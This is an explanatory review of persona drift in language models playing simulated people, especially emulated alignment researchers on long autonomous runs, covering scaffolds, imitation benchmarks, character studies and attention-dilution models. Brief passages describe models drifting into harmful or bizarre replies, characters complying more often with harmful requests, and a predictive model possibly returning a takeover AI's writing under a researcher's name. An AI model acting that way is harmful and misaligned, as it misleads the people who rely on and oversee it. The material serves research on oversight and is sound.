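# Persona drift in simulated individuals over long autonomous agent runs

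## What a simulated person is and what it means for one to drift

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It is trained on the writing of many people, so it can continue a text as a novelist, a customer service agent or a particular scientist would. Developers and users can give the model a persona, which is a character for it to speak and act as. A simulated individual is a persona of one specific person about whom the model has information. An emulated researcher is a simulated individual modeled on a real researcher and given research to do.

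Persona drift is a change over a run in how closely the model's behavior matches the persona it started with. For example, a model that answers convincingly as a named scientist in its first reply may, several hundred replies later, answer much as it would with no persona. Drift matters because several people have proposed putting emulated researchers to work, some of them for long stretches without supervision. No study so far has followed an emulated researcher through a long run, so the evidence comes from related cases such as fictional characters in long chats, coding assistants and simulated students.

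### Giving a model a persona

A model has a persona before anyone assigns it one. According to *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), developers first train the model to predict text, which enables it to play many characters. They then train it further, on selected conversations and human ratings of its replies, to play one character: a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant. Any other persona has to displace this default assistant.

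The cheapest way to do so is a system prompt, a block of privileged instructions placed before the conversation. For a simulated individual it might give the person's name, career, opinions and working habits. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, write the model's reply at round *t* of a dialogue as

$$r_t = f(p, h_{t-1}, u_t)$$

where *f* is the model, *p* the system prompt with the persona, *h* the history of all earlier messages and replies, and *u* the newest message. The persona description *p* keeps its length while *h* grows with every round. After a hundred rounds the description is a small part of what the model reads, and a good deal of the rest is text that the model itself produced.

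A developer can also add long excerpts of the person's own writing. In *Guardian Angels*, the essayist Gwern Branwen (2026) reports that 100,000 tokens of his prose (a token is a word or a piece of one) do not make a chatbot write like him. He thinks this is because examples in a prompt mostly help a model find a pattern it learned in training, and assistant training has narrowed the range of patterns it will produce. This is one author's judgment of imitations of himself, though he has been attempting them since the models of 2019 and 2020.

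He prefers fine-tuning, which means training the model further on the person's text so that the persona enters its weights, the stored numbers that determine its output. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats prompting and fine-tuning as two ways of narrowing the model's predictions to the text that a particular source would produce. The difference between them matters considerably for drift, because later text can outweigh a persona in a prompt and a software fault can delete it, whereas ordinary fine-tuned weights stay the same for the whole run. Training does seem to help. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on whole conversations cut persona inconsistency by over 55%.

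### What happens in an autonomous run

A model does nothing between requests. It becomes an agent through a scaffold, the software that supplies its text, runs its tools and restarts its sessions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold assembles a prompt and sends it to the model, which returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as running a command or searching the web. If the model requests a tool, the scaffold runs it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating until the model returns a final message.

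Each model action in this cycle is an agent step, and one user message can set off hundreds of them. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a coding session with 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps. An emulated researcher working alone would have far fewer user turns for the same number of steps.

A model's context is the text available to it when it produces its next output. Codex resends the context with every request rather than relying on the server to store it, so the persona is present only if the scaffold includes it each time. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, traced one agent's loss of its persona to a scaffold that supplied the description when a session began but omitted it whenever the session resumed.

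Contexts also have a maximum size, and a long run will exceed it. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the scaffold replaces the context with a shorter summary and the run continues from there. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes how this works in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The model summarizes its history, keeping architectural decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details and dropping redundant tool outputs. It then continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. These priorities are sensible for software, but they don't include a person's tone and habits of thought, so a scaffold for an emulated researcher would have to preserve those in some other way.

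Some scaffolds instead clear the context entirely and start a fresh agent with a structured note about the state of the work, as engineers at Anthropic have done. The fresh agent may receive the persona description again, but it has no earlier replies from which to pick up the persona's manner. Restarts also follow crashes. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a design that stores a log of all events outside the scaffold, so that a replacement scaffold can read the log and resume from the last event. The full history survives, although the scaffold still controls how much of it the model sees.

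A run of a thousand steps is a series of separate requests to the model. Whether the character stays consistent from one request to the next depends on the model's weights, which also encode the default assistant persona, and on whatever text the scaffold passes along.

### Proposals to emulate researchers

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the ends that people intend for them. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who posts as johnswentworth, considers having a model simulate a group of such researchers and letting them solve the problem. He hopes they would do at least as well as the originals and work faster than real time. Ideally, the simulated researchers would work in a stable environment for a long time. Most people instead imagine a model that predicts research outputs, such as a post Wentworth might write in 2050, and he doubts that this approach can be taken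 very far. A model good enough to predict 2050 might also predict that an AI has taken over by then, and return that AI's writing under his name.

Hubinger and colleagues develop a similar plan at length. They would show a model evidence of a researcher starting a project and ask it for the outcome a year later, to get the results of a long research process. Their condition for trusting a model's step-by-step reasoning bears directly on drift, because it requires knowing what sort of reasoner the model is predicting at each step. Careful initial instructions establish this only for the start of the run.

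A more modest variant is to fine-tune the strongest available model on only a researcher's published papers, posts and comments, and to build a new replica when a stronger model appears. The hope is that colleagues can consult this imperfect stand-in at any hour, for example to look for flaws in a plan for confining a dangerous system or to criticize a research agenda.

Branwen's "guardian angel" is a more personal system that would emulate a single user's values and preferences to multiply what that user can do. For his own writing, he is aiming at a factor of 100. In the summer of 2026 he was exploring a prototype, a model of under 100 billion parameters fine-tuned on about a gigabyte of his chat logs, essays and comments. He does not expect such systems to solve alignment in general. He also thinks drift in their values is tolerable if it stays slow and subtle over a human lifetime, since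 the system can always ask the person it emulates. An emulated researcher running alone for a thousand steps can't be corrected this way, so whether it still deserves the trust placed in the original person depends on how closely it still imitates them.

### One name for two phenomena

Researchers use "persona drift" for two changes that run in nearly opposite directions.

One kind of drift is reversion, in which a model moves from its assigned persona toward the default assistant. Luz de Araujo and colleagues had models play fictional characters in dialogues of more than 100 rounds. As the dialogues went on, the replies grew more like those of the same models with no persona. Leins and colleagues, who simulate students, likewise define persona drift as a progressive divergence from the assigned role.

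The other is drift of the default assistant toward a different character. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) defines persona drift as gradual movement away from the personality that the model's provider specified. Lu and colleagues study the same kind of drift and found that conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, or about the model's own workings, moved models away from the assistant character and sometimes into harmful or bizarre replies. Ding and colleagues find a milder form in coding sessions. A model that would disclaim any preference in a fresh chat may, after hours of debugging, name Python as its favorite language. They define drift as a change in register, meaning a reply's manner of speech, and assume no lasting identity underneath.

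The literature does not always distinguish the loss of an assigned persona from drift away from the provider's default personality. In an early and much-cited study, *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) set two copies of a chatbot talking to each other under different system prompts, and tested after each round whether one copy still followed its own. Within eight rounds its compliance had dropped significantly, and it had begun to follow the other copy's instructions as well. The system prompts were instructions such as "Always reply in French", so the study measured the loss of assigned behaviour, but *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* presents it as evidence of drift from the provider's personality. The result also shows that a model losing its assigned persona can take on the character of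 whoever it is talking to instead of returning to the default assistant.

For a simulated individual, the main worry is reversion, since an emulated researcher who fades into the default assistant no longer emulates anyone. Several of the best measurements instead track drift away from the default assistant. Lu and colleagues measure a model's distance from the assistant using its internal activity, and Ding and colleagues study real sessions with thousands of steps, but both treat the default assistant as the starting point, so their scores can't be applied unchanged to simulated individuals. Ding and colleagues use a judge model, a language model that grades another model's replies, to give 3 points to a fully assistant-like reply and 0 to a drifted one. A faithful emulation of an opinionated researcher would score close to 0 from the start, and its score would rise as it reverted to the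 assistant.

One finding does carry over, which is that a long working session can change a model's manner even when nobody has asked it to play a part. An emulated researcher might therefore end up with whatever manner the assistant has drifted to by then, rather than the one it has in a fresh chat, though neither group tested this.

### Four things that can drift

A persona includes self-identification (who the model takes "I" to be), style, stated views, and ways of reasoning, which need not change together. Suppose a laboratory emulates Hanna Okkonen, an invented researcher who writes tersely and distrusts tests that companies run on their own models, and asks the emulation to examine a new method for detecting deception in AI systems.

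| | Step 1 | Step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-identification | Refers to "my 2019 result" | Refers to "Dr. Okkonen's 2019 result" and describes itself as an AI assisting her project |
| Style | "Probably breaks on short inputs. Checking." | A cheerful summary in bullet points, with an offer of further help |
| Stated views | Company self-testing is worth very little | Company self-testing is a valuable part of a layered approach |
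| Ways of reasoning | Looks for the smallest case in which the method ought to fail | Runs the standard benchmark, reports the average and suggests a larger run |

Here all four are lost, but in the studies some are lost while others remain. Lu and colleagues selected 50 roles close to the assistant, including "researcher", and observed that models typically adopt such roles while still calling themselves an AI. An emulated researcher may therefore fail on self-identification at step 1 and do reasonably well on the rest. Fraile Navarro found agents that chatted normally with their user but, when asked directly, identified themselves as Claude, the underlying model, instead of the persona they had started with.

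A persona's stated views can also last longer than its behavior. Leins and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by members of the same group, report that models keep answering direct questions in persona while the persona fades from their unprompted conversation. An auditor who gives an emulated researcher a questionnaire about its opinions could therefore be reassured even though the agent's daily work has already changed.

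Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave separate scores for style, staying in character and knowledge of the character's background. All three declined, so the parts do sometimes decline together. None of these studies scores how a persona works through a problem. For an emulated researcher that is the most serious gap, because the laboratory wanted Okkonen for her reasoning. If only her reasoning changed (the last row of the table), the laboratory would be getting the default assistant's research under her name, and a colleague skimming the notes would see nothing wrong, because her name, prose and opinions would be the same as before.

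## How closely models imitate individual researchers before any drift

In the Okkonen example, the emulation was assumed to reason like the real researcher at step 1 but not at step 1,000. Current models may not reason like the researcher even at step 1. In tests on particular people, they copy how a person writes much more readily than how that person approaches problems. An emulation therefore probably starts its run reasoning less like the original researcher than its writing suggests.

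Some software already simulates named scientists. *DeepConnect* (2026) describes a tool for finding collaborators in other fields. The tool gives GPT-5.1 a researcher's name, research areas and paper abstracts, and the user can then rehearse a first conversation with the simulated researcher. The model is instructed to reflect that person's academic perspective and to admit when a topic is outside their documented expertise. It is doubtful that a model can learn much of someone's perspective from their papers.

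### A benchmark of 217 researchers

Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, tested how closely models imitate individual researchers, using 3,422 papers by 217 AI researchers. They used only first-author papers, since the first author usually contributes most of the ideas. From each introduction they extracted four elements: the background, the motivation, the approach (the main idea and what inspired it) and the solution (how the approach was carried out). Doctoral students did this by hand for 100 of the researchers, and the main results come from those 100.

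They then sorted each researcher's papers by topic and reserved the newest topic for testing. A model given five of a researcher's papers on kernel methods can do well on the sixth by proposing kernel methods again. This works less well on a new topic, where the model has to rely on the researcher's more general habits, such as which problems they consider worth solving.

For each test paper, the model receives the research problem and writes an approach and a solution. A judge model, GPT-5-nano, compares the answer with a profile of the researcher's habits and gives a score from 1 to 5 on each of five dimensions:

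- **Premise:** how the researcher frames problems, for example treating optimization as a question of probability.
- **Strategy:** which trade-offs they prefer, for example interpretable methods over raw performance.
- **Logic:** how their arguments get from a difficulty to a proposal.
- **Keywords:** their habitual vocabulary.
- **Taboos:** whether the answer avoids approaches that the researcher has criticized.

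A score of 3 means generic academic work that any researcher in the field could have written, and a 5 means a full match. Gu and colleagues varied what the model received along with the problem. The averages cover all five dimensions, and Qwen-3 refers to the version with 8 billion parameters.

| Extra material | Qwen-3: premise | Qwen-3: strategy | Qwen-3: average | GPT-5.1: premise | GPT-5.1: strategy | GPT-5.1: average |
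|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.51 | 3.66 | 3.52 | 4.16 | 4.39 | 4.18 |
| Two papers by another author | 3.28 | 3.53 | 3.36 | 4.08 | 4.33 | 4.10 |
| Two of the author's own papers, on earlier topics | 3.51 | 3.72 | 3.56 | 4.26 | 4.45 | 4.22 |
| Two of the author's own papers, on the same topic | 4.07 | 4.26 | 4.03 | 4.51 | 4.63 | 4.40 |
| The author's actual motivation and core idea | 4.29 | 4.38 | 4.17 | 4.64 | 4.69 | 4.50 |

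Giving Qwen-3 the author's own history barely improves its scores. Premise stays at 3.51, strategy rises by 0.06, and keywords get slightly worse. Only taboos improve noticeably, from 3.62 to 3.83. Larger models score higher overall, but they gain no more from the history. The average rises by 0.04 for Llama-3.1-8B and by 0.05 for both GPT-5.1 and a Qwen-3 model with 235 billion parameters. Claude Haiku 4.5 gains 0.12, and Gemini 2.5 gains nothing. Much stronger models have come out since and may do better.

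Gu and colleagues are more positive, concluding that models do respond to who the author is because they score 0.07 to 0.28 points higher with the author's own history than with another author's. That conclusion is true, but much of the gap arises because irrelevant papers lower the score, and models do worse with another author's papers than with none at all. The comparison with no papers matters more for drift, because a model that reverts falls back on its own defaults.

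The larger jump comes with papers on the same topic, which contain methods that the model can reuse. Three doctoral students rated 100 answers per condition. When GPT-5.1 had the author's earlier work, they classed 51% of its answers as simple imitation of that work, 38% as failed attempts at something deeper, and 2% as carrying over the author's way of thinking. For the largest Qwen-3 model, that last figure was 0%. Same-topic papers raised it only to 4% for GPT-5.1 and 1% for Qwen-3. The raters agreed only moderately, but successes were so rare that this hardly affects the result.

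*MirrorMind* (2025) reports a more encouraging result on an easier task. Given a scientist's recent papers, a model had to pick which of ten candidates the scientist wrote next. Across 200 scientists, Qwen3-14B was right 37% of the time without a memory system and 49% with one, compared with 10% for guessing. The memory system added searchable papers, summaries of how the scientist's interests had changed, and a map of their favored concepts. But scientists often write several papers on the same subject, so a model can do well on this task by recognizing the subject matter.

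A long research run might start close to the researcher's published work and then move wherever the results lead. This change of topic alone could make an emulation seem to drift over a thousand steps. Qwen-3, for example, scores 0.47 points lower when the researcher's past papers are all on other topics than when they are on the same topic. To rule this out, an auditor would need test problems equally far in topic from those papers at the start and end of the run.

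### Better prompts and further training

Gu and colleagues also tried to improve how well the small Llama and Qwen models imitated researchers. Their simplest method was to estimate the researcher's personality traits from two papers and add those traits to the prompt. This helped a little, raising Qwen-3's strategy score from 3.66 to 3.81.

A longer procedure starts from that draft, searches the researcher's earlier papers for relevant details to add, and then has the model rewrite the result in the role of the named researcher. Qwen-3 reached 4.01 on premise and 4.18 on strategy, with an average 0.46 above its score with no history. Llama-3.1 gained about half as much. However, the final rewrite follows a written profile of the researcher's premises, strategy, logic, keywords and taboos, which are the same things the judge scores. Some of the gain may come from the model tailoring its answers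 to the judge's criteria, and the human raters did not assess these answers. Even so, a laboratory could write such a profile for its own emulation, and this procedure looks like the most promising of the methods tried.

Fine-tuning did not improve the premise score. Gu and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen-3 on each researcher's earlier papers, and the score was 3.50, against 3.51 for the model without fine-tuning. They also trained a single model on all the researchers, with a profile identifying whom to imitate. Its answers shared more words with the real papers, but the premise score fell to 2.71 and the logic score to 2.59.

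Fine-tuning may make a persona more durable, but these results give little reason to think it also teaches the model to reason like the researcher. But the training sets were small, because each researcher had on average fewer than 19 papers, including those held back for testing. Branwen's prototype has far more personal text to learn from, so it might do better.

### How far to trust these scores

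The scores reflect what a model picks up from a couple of papers more than how good the best possible emulation would be. Outside the rewriting procedure, the prompt tells the model that it is a brilliant researcher and offers the past papers as inspiration, but never asks it to act as their author. Each test is also a single answer, so the results don't show whether the model would keep to a researcher's habits through failed experiments and changes of plan.

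Introductions are also an imperfect record of thinking. Authors write them after seeing the results, and coauthors, reviewers and the conventions of the field shape them. Introductions leave out most dead ends, and a good researcher's judgment may show most clearly in which dead ends they abandon early.

Another weakness is the judge, GPT-5-nano, a small model. It gave GPT-5.1 an average of 4.18 when GPT-5.1 was given no information about the author, well above the 3 meant for generic work. The problem statement may reveal how its author thinks, the judge may reward general quality, or GPT-5.1 may have seen some of these public papers in training. Any of these would inflate the starting level without making the model better at imitating one person.

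### Sounding like a particular person

Models are considerably better at sounding like someone. In an early demonstration, *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and collected four answers to each from the model, without selecting the best. Participants then tried to pick Dennett's answer out of the five.

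Schwitzgebel and colleagues asked 25 experts on Dennett's work to tell his answers to questions from a language model's. The experts picked Dennett's answer 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing and the 80% the researchers had expected. On two of the questions, they chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's own. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, at 48%, while ordinary participants scored close to chance. Some of the model's answers sounded like Dennett but misstated his views.

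GPT-3 was trained only to predict text, so it had no default assistant persona to displace. Newer models have one, and prompting alone often fails to hide it. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), models and professionally trained writers imitated well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. When the models were only prompted, readers with similar training strongly preferred the human imitations for fidelity of style. After the researchers fine-tuned the models on each author's complete works, the preference reversed, and such a reader had an estimated 74% chance of choosing the AI passage. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) describes the same reversal among expert readers. The models' passages were compared with other imitations rather than the authors' own writing, but fine-tuning clearly transferred style, whereas Gu and colleagues found that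 it did not improve reasoning.

How convincing a simulation of a private individual seems depends heavily on who is judging. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) simulated a volunteer from ten years of private messages. Five strangers, who had only a basic profile of the volunteer, ranked some simulated replies above the real ones. Seven people who had known the volunteer for at least three years picked the real replies most often. Fine-tuning mainly helped with casual conversation, where tone and brevity matter, while searching the old messages helped more with opinions and preferences. The best simulations combined both methods.

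A model can also overdo a style. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) had friends of the lead author chat with two participants at once and decide which was him. They chose an AI imitating him over another friend imitating him in 7 of 10 rounds, and chose the real man over the AI in 13 of 20. Neither result differs reliably from chance in so small a sample, but the interviews afterwards are more informative. Friends noticed that the AI used too many emojis and used a catchphrase too early in the conversation. They also said it lacked his initiative and his readiness to push back when someone insulted him. The prompt told the model to stay on topic, which may have discouraged disagreement, but a laboratory that wants a critic of its safety plans would need those same qualities.

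Simulations of ordinary people also tend to lose each person's distinctive traits. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) lists "insufficient individuation" among five distortions found in 19 studies of simulated survey respondents. Such studies, like the better-known simulations of 1,052 US adults, provide little evidence on whether a model can solve problems the way a particular researcher does.

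### How much there is to lose

A weak start limits how much drift anyone could detect later. Suppose an emulation consists of Qwen-3 and two of the researcher's earlier papers, and that during a run it loses every trace of the researcher and answers as plain Qwen-3 would. Its average falls from 3.56 to 3.52. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of size *δ* at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor must score about

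$$n \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

independent answers early in the run and the same number late in the run, where *σ* is the standard deviation of individual scores. If *σ* is 0.7, a value assumed here for illustration, detecting a fall of 0.04 takes about 4,800 answers at each point. For the rewriting procedure, where a complete loss would cost 0.46, fewer than 40 would do. A steady score is therefore reassuring only if the emulation began well above the plain model. Otherwise the score would look much the same after a complete reversion.

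A loss of style is much easier to see. If Okkonen's terse notes turned into cheerful bullet points, a colleague would notice within a few messages. People seem to rely on such cues to identify each other. When Wellyanto and colleagues had groups of three acquaintances play an all-human version of their game, most groups judged identity by word choice, typing habits and a couple of broad personality traits, and seldom mentioned values or preferences.

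Colleagues might therefore take an emulated researcher's fading voice as a sign that its research had deteriorated, when the reasoning had been the default assistant's all along. They might also credit an emulation that kept its voice with Okkonen's judgment, which it never had. Before starting a long run, a laboratory could give the same new problems to the emulation, to the same model without a persona and, if she is willing, to Okkonen herself. If the emulation's choice of experiments is no closer to hers than the plain model's, the emulation has no individual reasoning for drift to remove.

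## Assigned characters in conversations of a hundred rounds

Famous fictional characters usually give a model a distinct persona from the start. A model told to play Gaston, the vain hunter from *Beauty and the Beast*, already differs plainly in its first reply from the same model with no persona, so researchers can watch the difference shrink. Luz de Araujo and colleagues did this with eight characters and seven models, in conversations of 102 rounds. The characters faded well before the models' contexts were full, and they faded faster when the user wanted help with everyday tasks than when the user asked about the character.

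### One conversation cut at ten points

Besides Gaston, the characters included the office manager Michael Scott, the vampire Lestat de Lioncourt and the computer HAL 9000. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama-Nemotron. A system prompt described the character in a paragraph and told the model to stay in character even if someone asked whether it was an AI.

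Each model held two kinds of conversation in each role. In interviews, the user asked about the character, such as about childhood memories or a favorite book. In task conversations, the user sent requests that real people had typed to chatbots, such as for a shortbread recipe or a plan for four days in Lyon. The researchers ran every conversation twice, with the questions in a different order each time.

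Holding a new hundred-round conversation for every test question would have cost far too much. Instead, the researchers cut each finished conversation at ten evenly spaced points, from 0 rounds to all 102, and attached every test question to each of the ten resulting openings. The model then answered the same question as if the user had asked it at the start, after 11 rounds, after 22 and so on. The score at a given cut is

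$$M(f, p, h_k, D) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} s\big(f(p, h_k, x)\big)$$

where *f* and *p* are again the model and the persona prompt, *h<sub>k</sub>* is the first *k* rounds of the conversation, *D* a set of test questions and *s* the rule for scoring one answer. Only *h<sub>k</sub>* changes from cut to cut, so a change in the average reflects the conversation and not a harder set of questions. The test questions also leave no trace in the conversation, so an early test can't disturb a later one.

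The no-persona baseline is the same calculation with *p* left empty. A long conversation can make any model worse at following instructions, and the baseline shows how much of a decline is unrelated to the character. It also shows whether a model that moves away from Gaston is returning to its default behavior or changing into something else.

A judge model scored most of the answers, and one of the researchers re-rated 250 of them as a check. On replies from the conversations, the two gave the same score on a five-point scale 64% of the time and were within a point of each other 94% of the time. They agreed almost perfectly about refusals, but barely more often than chance about which of two answers to a general instruction was better.

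### What the characters lost

The judge rated every reply for knowledge of the character's background, for style, and for in-character consistency, which meant avoiding remarks such as "as a language model". The table compares later rounds with the start of the conversation.

| Measure | Interviews | Task conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, style and in-character consistency | Clearly lower only in the last rounds | Clearly lower from round 7, with no recovery |
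| Big Five personality traits | Further from the character, closer to the baseline | The same, and closer still to the baseline |
| Questions about the character's life and expertise | Worse at every later cut | Worse at every later cut |
| General instructions | Better, reaching the baseline's level | Better at first, then declining |
| Refusing harmful requests | More often | More often, but less so than in interviews |
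| Refusing harmless requests | More often | Less often |

Luz de Araujo and colleagues asked each character 44 open-ended questions and had the judge rate the answers on the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They then compared the ratings with published profiles of the character. The answers moved away from those profiles and toward the traits of the model with no persona.

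Vocabulary followed the same pattern. At the start, Gemini's answers as Gaston stood out for words such as "magnificent", while its answers without a persona stood out for phrases such as "as an AI". Over the conversation, the character's typical words became rarer and the baseline's became more common. By the end, the number of word patterns that distinguished the two sets of answers had fallen by 41%, though the characters were still partly recognizable after 102 rounds.

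Some effects of reversion are ones a developer would want. The characters initially followed general instructions less well than the plain models and complied more often with harmful requests, and both gaps narrowed as the characters faded. The finding on harmful requests is more reliable, because the judge and the human rater agreed poorly on general instructions. On a stricter test, with constraints that software can check, the characters' accuracy mostly didn't change significantly from the start.

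Sensitive questions could make a model abruptly drop its character and answer as an assistant. After 102 rounds of interview as Lestat, Gemma 3 broke character completely when asked simply what kind of drug crack is. It said "I am programmed to be a safe and helpful AI assistant" and refused to answer. After 102 rounds of tasks, it answered the question, even though the interviews had preserved more of Lestat's manner overall. An average fidelity score can hide such breaks, and an emulated researcher who studies dangerous systems might often face similar questions.

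Larger models kept their characters better. Across three size classes, each step up reduced the loss on questions about the character by about 18 points. The loss remained significant even in Gemini, the strongest model tested.

### Why tasks wear a character down faster

Running out of context does not explain the decline. The longest conversations were between 60,000 and 110,000 tokens, and the models could take in at least 131,000. Gemini's longest conversation used 87,000 tokens of a one-million-token context window. The full persona description was in context for every reply.

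Luz de Araujo and colleagues think that interviews keep the model in its role, while tasks pull it toward other goals. A question about Lestat's childhood can only be answered well as Lestat, but a shortbread recipe is much the same whoever gives it. Each reply then becomes part of the context the model continues from. After fifty interview questions, that context contains fifty replies in Lestat's voice, whereas after fifty tasks it contains many recipes and travel plans in something close to the assistant's voice. The effect of earlier replies on later ones is inferred from the design, since the researchers did not edit the earlier replies to test it.

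The choice of requests may have added to the effect. The task list included "Who made you?" and "What data can you access?", which invite a chatbot to talk about itself. If the model answered even one of these out of character, that answer would remain in the context for the rest of the conversation.

Lu and colleagues measured models' internal activity and likewise found that conversations about coding and writing kept the models close to the default assistant. Ordinary work thus seems to favor the default assistant, whether or not the model has been assigned another character. This is a problem for an emulated researcher, whose run would consist almost entirely of work. However, a research project stays on one subject, while the task conversations jumped between subjects as different as Haitian politics and Rubik's cubes, which may have caused some of the damage.

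### Diluted attention

The most common explanation for the fading starts from how models read their context. Each time a model produces a token, components called attention heads distribute weights over all the earlier tokens. The weights in each head add up to 1, so tokens compete for them. If the persona takes up the first *P* tokens of a context of *t* tokens, the head's share of attention to the persona is

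$$\pi(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{P} \alpha_{t,i}$$

where *α<sub>t,i</sub>* is the weight on token *i*. A head that spread its attention evenly would give the persona a share of *P*/*t*. For a persona of 500 tokens, that is 10% in a context of 5,000 tokens but only 0.8% in one of 64,000, the length of the longest conversation with the smaller Gemma model.

Models do not spread their attention evenly. Li and colleagues, who found that chatbots stopped following their system prompts within eight rounds, tracked *π*(*t*), the share of attention on the system prompt, in one attention head of LLaMA2-7B over 12 conversations. The share stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply and fell sharply between turns, after the other speaker had added text. If attention were spread evenly, the share would decline smoothly no matter who was writing.

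Their explanation is geometric. The model represents each token as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the tokens of a system prompt occupy a narrow region of that space. The researchers prove, for a simplified model, that text the model generates from the prompt stays close to that region. Text from other sources can lie anywhere, so it widens the region in use, and the prompt makes up a smaller share of it. If this is right, an emulated researcher's persona would drift more from reading tool outputs and web pages than from reading an equal length of its own notes, though nobody has measured this in an agent.

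Li and colleagues acknowledge that they found only a correlation between the fading persona and falling attention to the system prompt, and they plotted attention in a much smaller model than the one whose drift they measured. They got better evidence by increasing attention to the prompt directly. Their method raises the prompt's share of attention from *π* to *π<sup>k</sup>*, with *k* between 0 and 1, so that with *k* = 0.5 a share of 1% becomes 10%. With this change, models followed their system prompts for longer but lost some accuracy on a general knowledge exam.

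A more direct measurement comes from Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*. The experiment gives a model two different prompts, follows both with exactly the same human-written text, and compares the model's internal states as it reads on. Since the text is identical, any remaining difference must come from the prompts. In trained models this difference shrinks roughly as

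$$\delta(t) \propto t^{-\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \approx 0.55 \text{ to } 0.7$$

so that ten times as much text leaves between 20% and 28% of the trace. Adding weight to the prompt to offset the dilution stopped or reversed the fading, which supports a causal role for attention. It also made models repeat their instructions in their replies. Xiang warns against reading too much into attention weights alone, because some tokens attract a great deal of attention while passing on almost no information. The measurements cover about 2,000 tokens at most, so extending the curve to a hundred-round conversation is guesswork.

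Holding the text fixed, however, leaves out an important effect of real conversations, where the prompt also shapes what the model writes and the model later reads its own writing. As the prompt's direct effect fades, a persona may survive mainly through earlier replies in its voice. That would explain why interviews preserve personas better than task conversations do. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found this difference even when the two had the same length in tokens, so dilution alone would not explain it.

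### Whether the drift levels off

If dilution simply continued, a persona would keep weakening for as long as the run lasted. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift instead settles at a stable level. They measure a model's divergence from a reference, GPT-4.1, which receives the same conversation along with the original goal:

$$D_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_t \,\|\, p_t)$$

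Here *q<sub>t</sub>* and *p<sub>t</sub>* are the probabilities that the tested model and the reference assign to possible next tokens at turn *t*, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0 when the two are identical. They describe its course with a recurrence:

$$D_{t+1} = D_t + g_t(D_t) + \eta_t - \delta_t$$

The term *g<sub>t</sub>* is the systematic tendency to drift, *η<sub>t</sub>* is bounded random noise, and *δ<sub>t</sub>* is the effect of any correction, such as a reminder of the goal. If *g<sub>t</sub>* turns negative when the divergence is large, it pulls the model back, and the process has an equilibrium *D*\* at which the expected change is zero. To estimate it, the researchers fit a straight line to the changes between turns:

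$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + bD_t + \eta_t, \qquad \hat{D}^* = -\frac{a}{b}$$

A negative *b* indicates a restoring force, and *b* was negative in every case. In the tests, models rewrote a passage under fixed rules while the user made conflicting requests, and played customers who wanted to exchange a product or book a flight. The estimated equilibrium was 14.8 for LLaMA-3.1-70B and 20.4 for the 8B version. Reminders lowered the 8B model's figure to 17.6 but raised the 70B model's to 15.7, although the paper describes a consistent downward shift.

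The fitted numbers are weaker evidence for a restoring force than they seem. Rearranging the line gives

$$D_{t+1} = a + (1 + b)D_t + \eta_t$$

and for LLaMA-3.1-70B *b* is −1.05, so the next value hardly depends on the current one. A list of unrelated random numbers would produce the same slope, because an unusually high number tends to precede a lower one. For the 8B model with reminders, *b* is −2.44. That multiplies any deviation from the equilibrium by −1.44 at each turn, so the fitted equation would swing ever more widely instead of settling.

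The rewriting task also lasted only eight turns. In the task conversations with fictional characters, the decline first became clear at round 7, so eight turns could easily be too few to show a slow decline. Because the reference is a different model, much of the divergence may reflect differences between GPT-4.1 and LLaMA that are present from the first turn.

It is still plausible that drift levels off, since a model that already answers exactly as it would without a persona can't revert any further. The important question for an emulated researcher is how much of the person remains at that point. Dongre and colleagues can't answer it because their reference model knows only the goal of the conversation. Gaston still differed from plain Gemini after 102 rounds, but this doesn't show whether the decline had stopped.

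### Drift as a distance between answers

A simpler measure needs no judge or reference model. In Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, the model answers three questions in character before a conversation starts and answers them again at intervals, in a separate copy of the conversation. The questions ask what values guide its decisions, how it copes with stress and what motivates it. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the drift at turn *t* is

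$$\text{Drift}^{(t)} = 1 - \cos\big(E(A^{(0)}),\, E(A^{(t)})\big)$$

where *A*<sup>(0)</sup> is the original answer, *A*<sup>(*t*)</sup> the later one and *E* the embedding. The value is 0 when the two embeddings point the same way and grows as they diverge.

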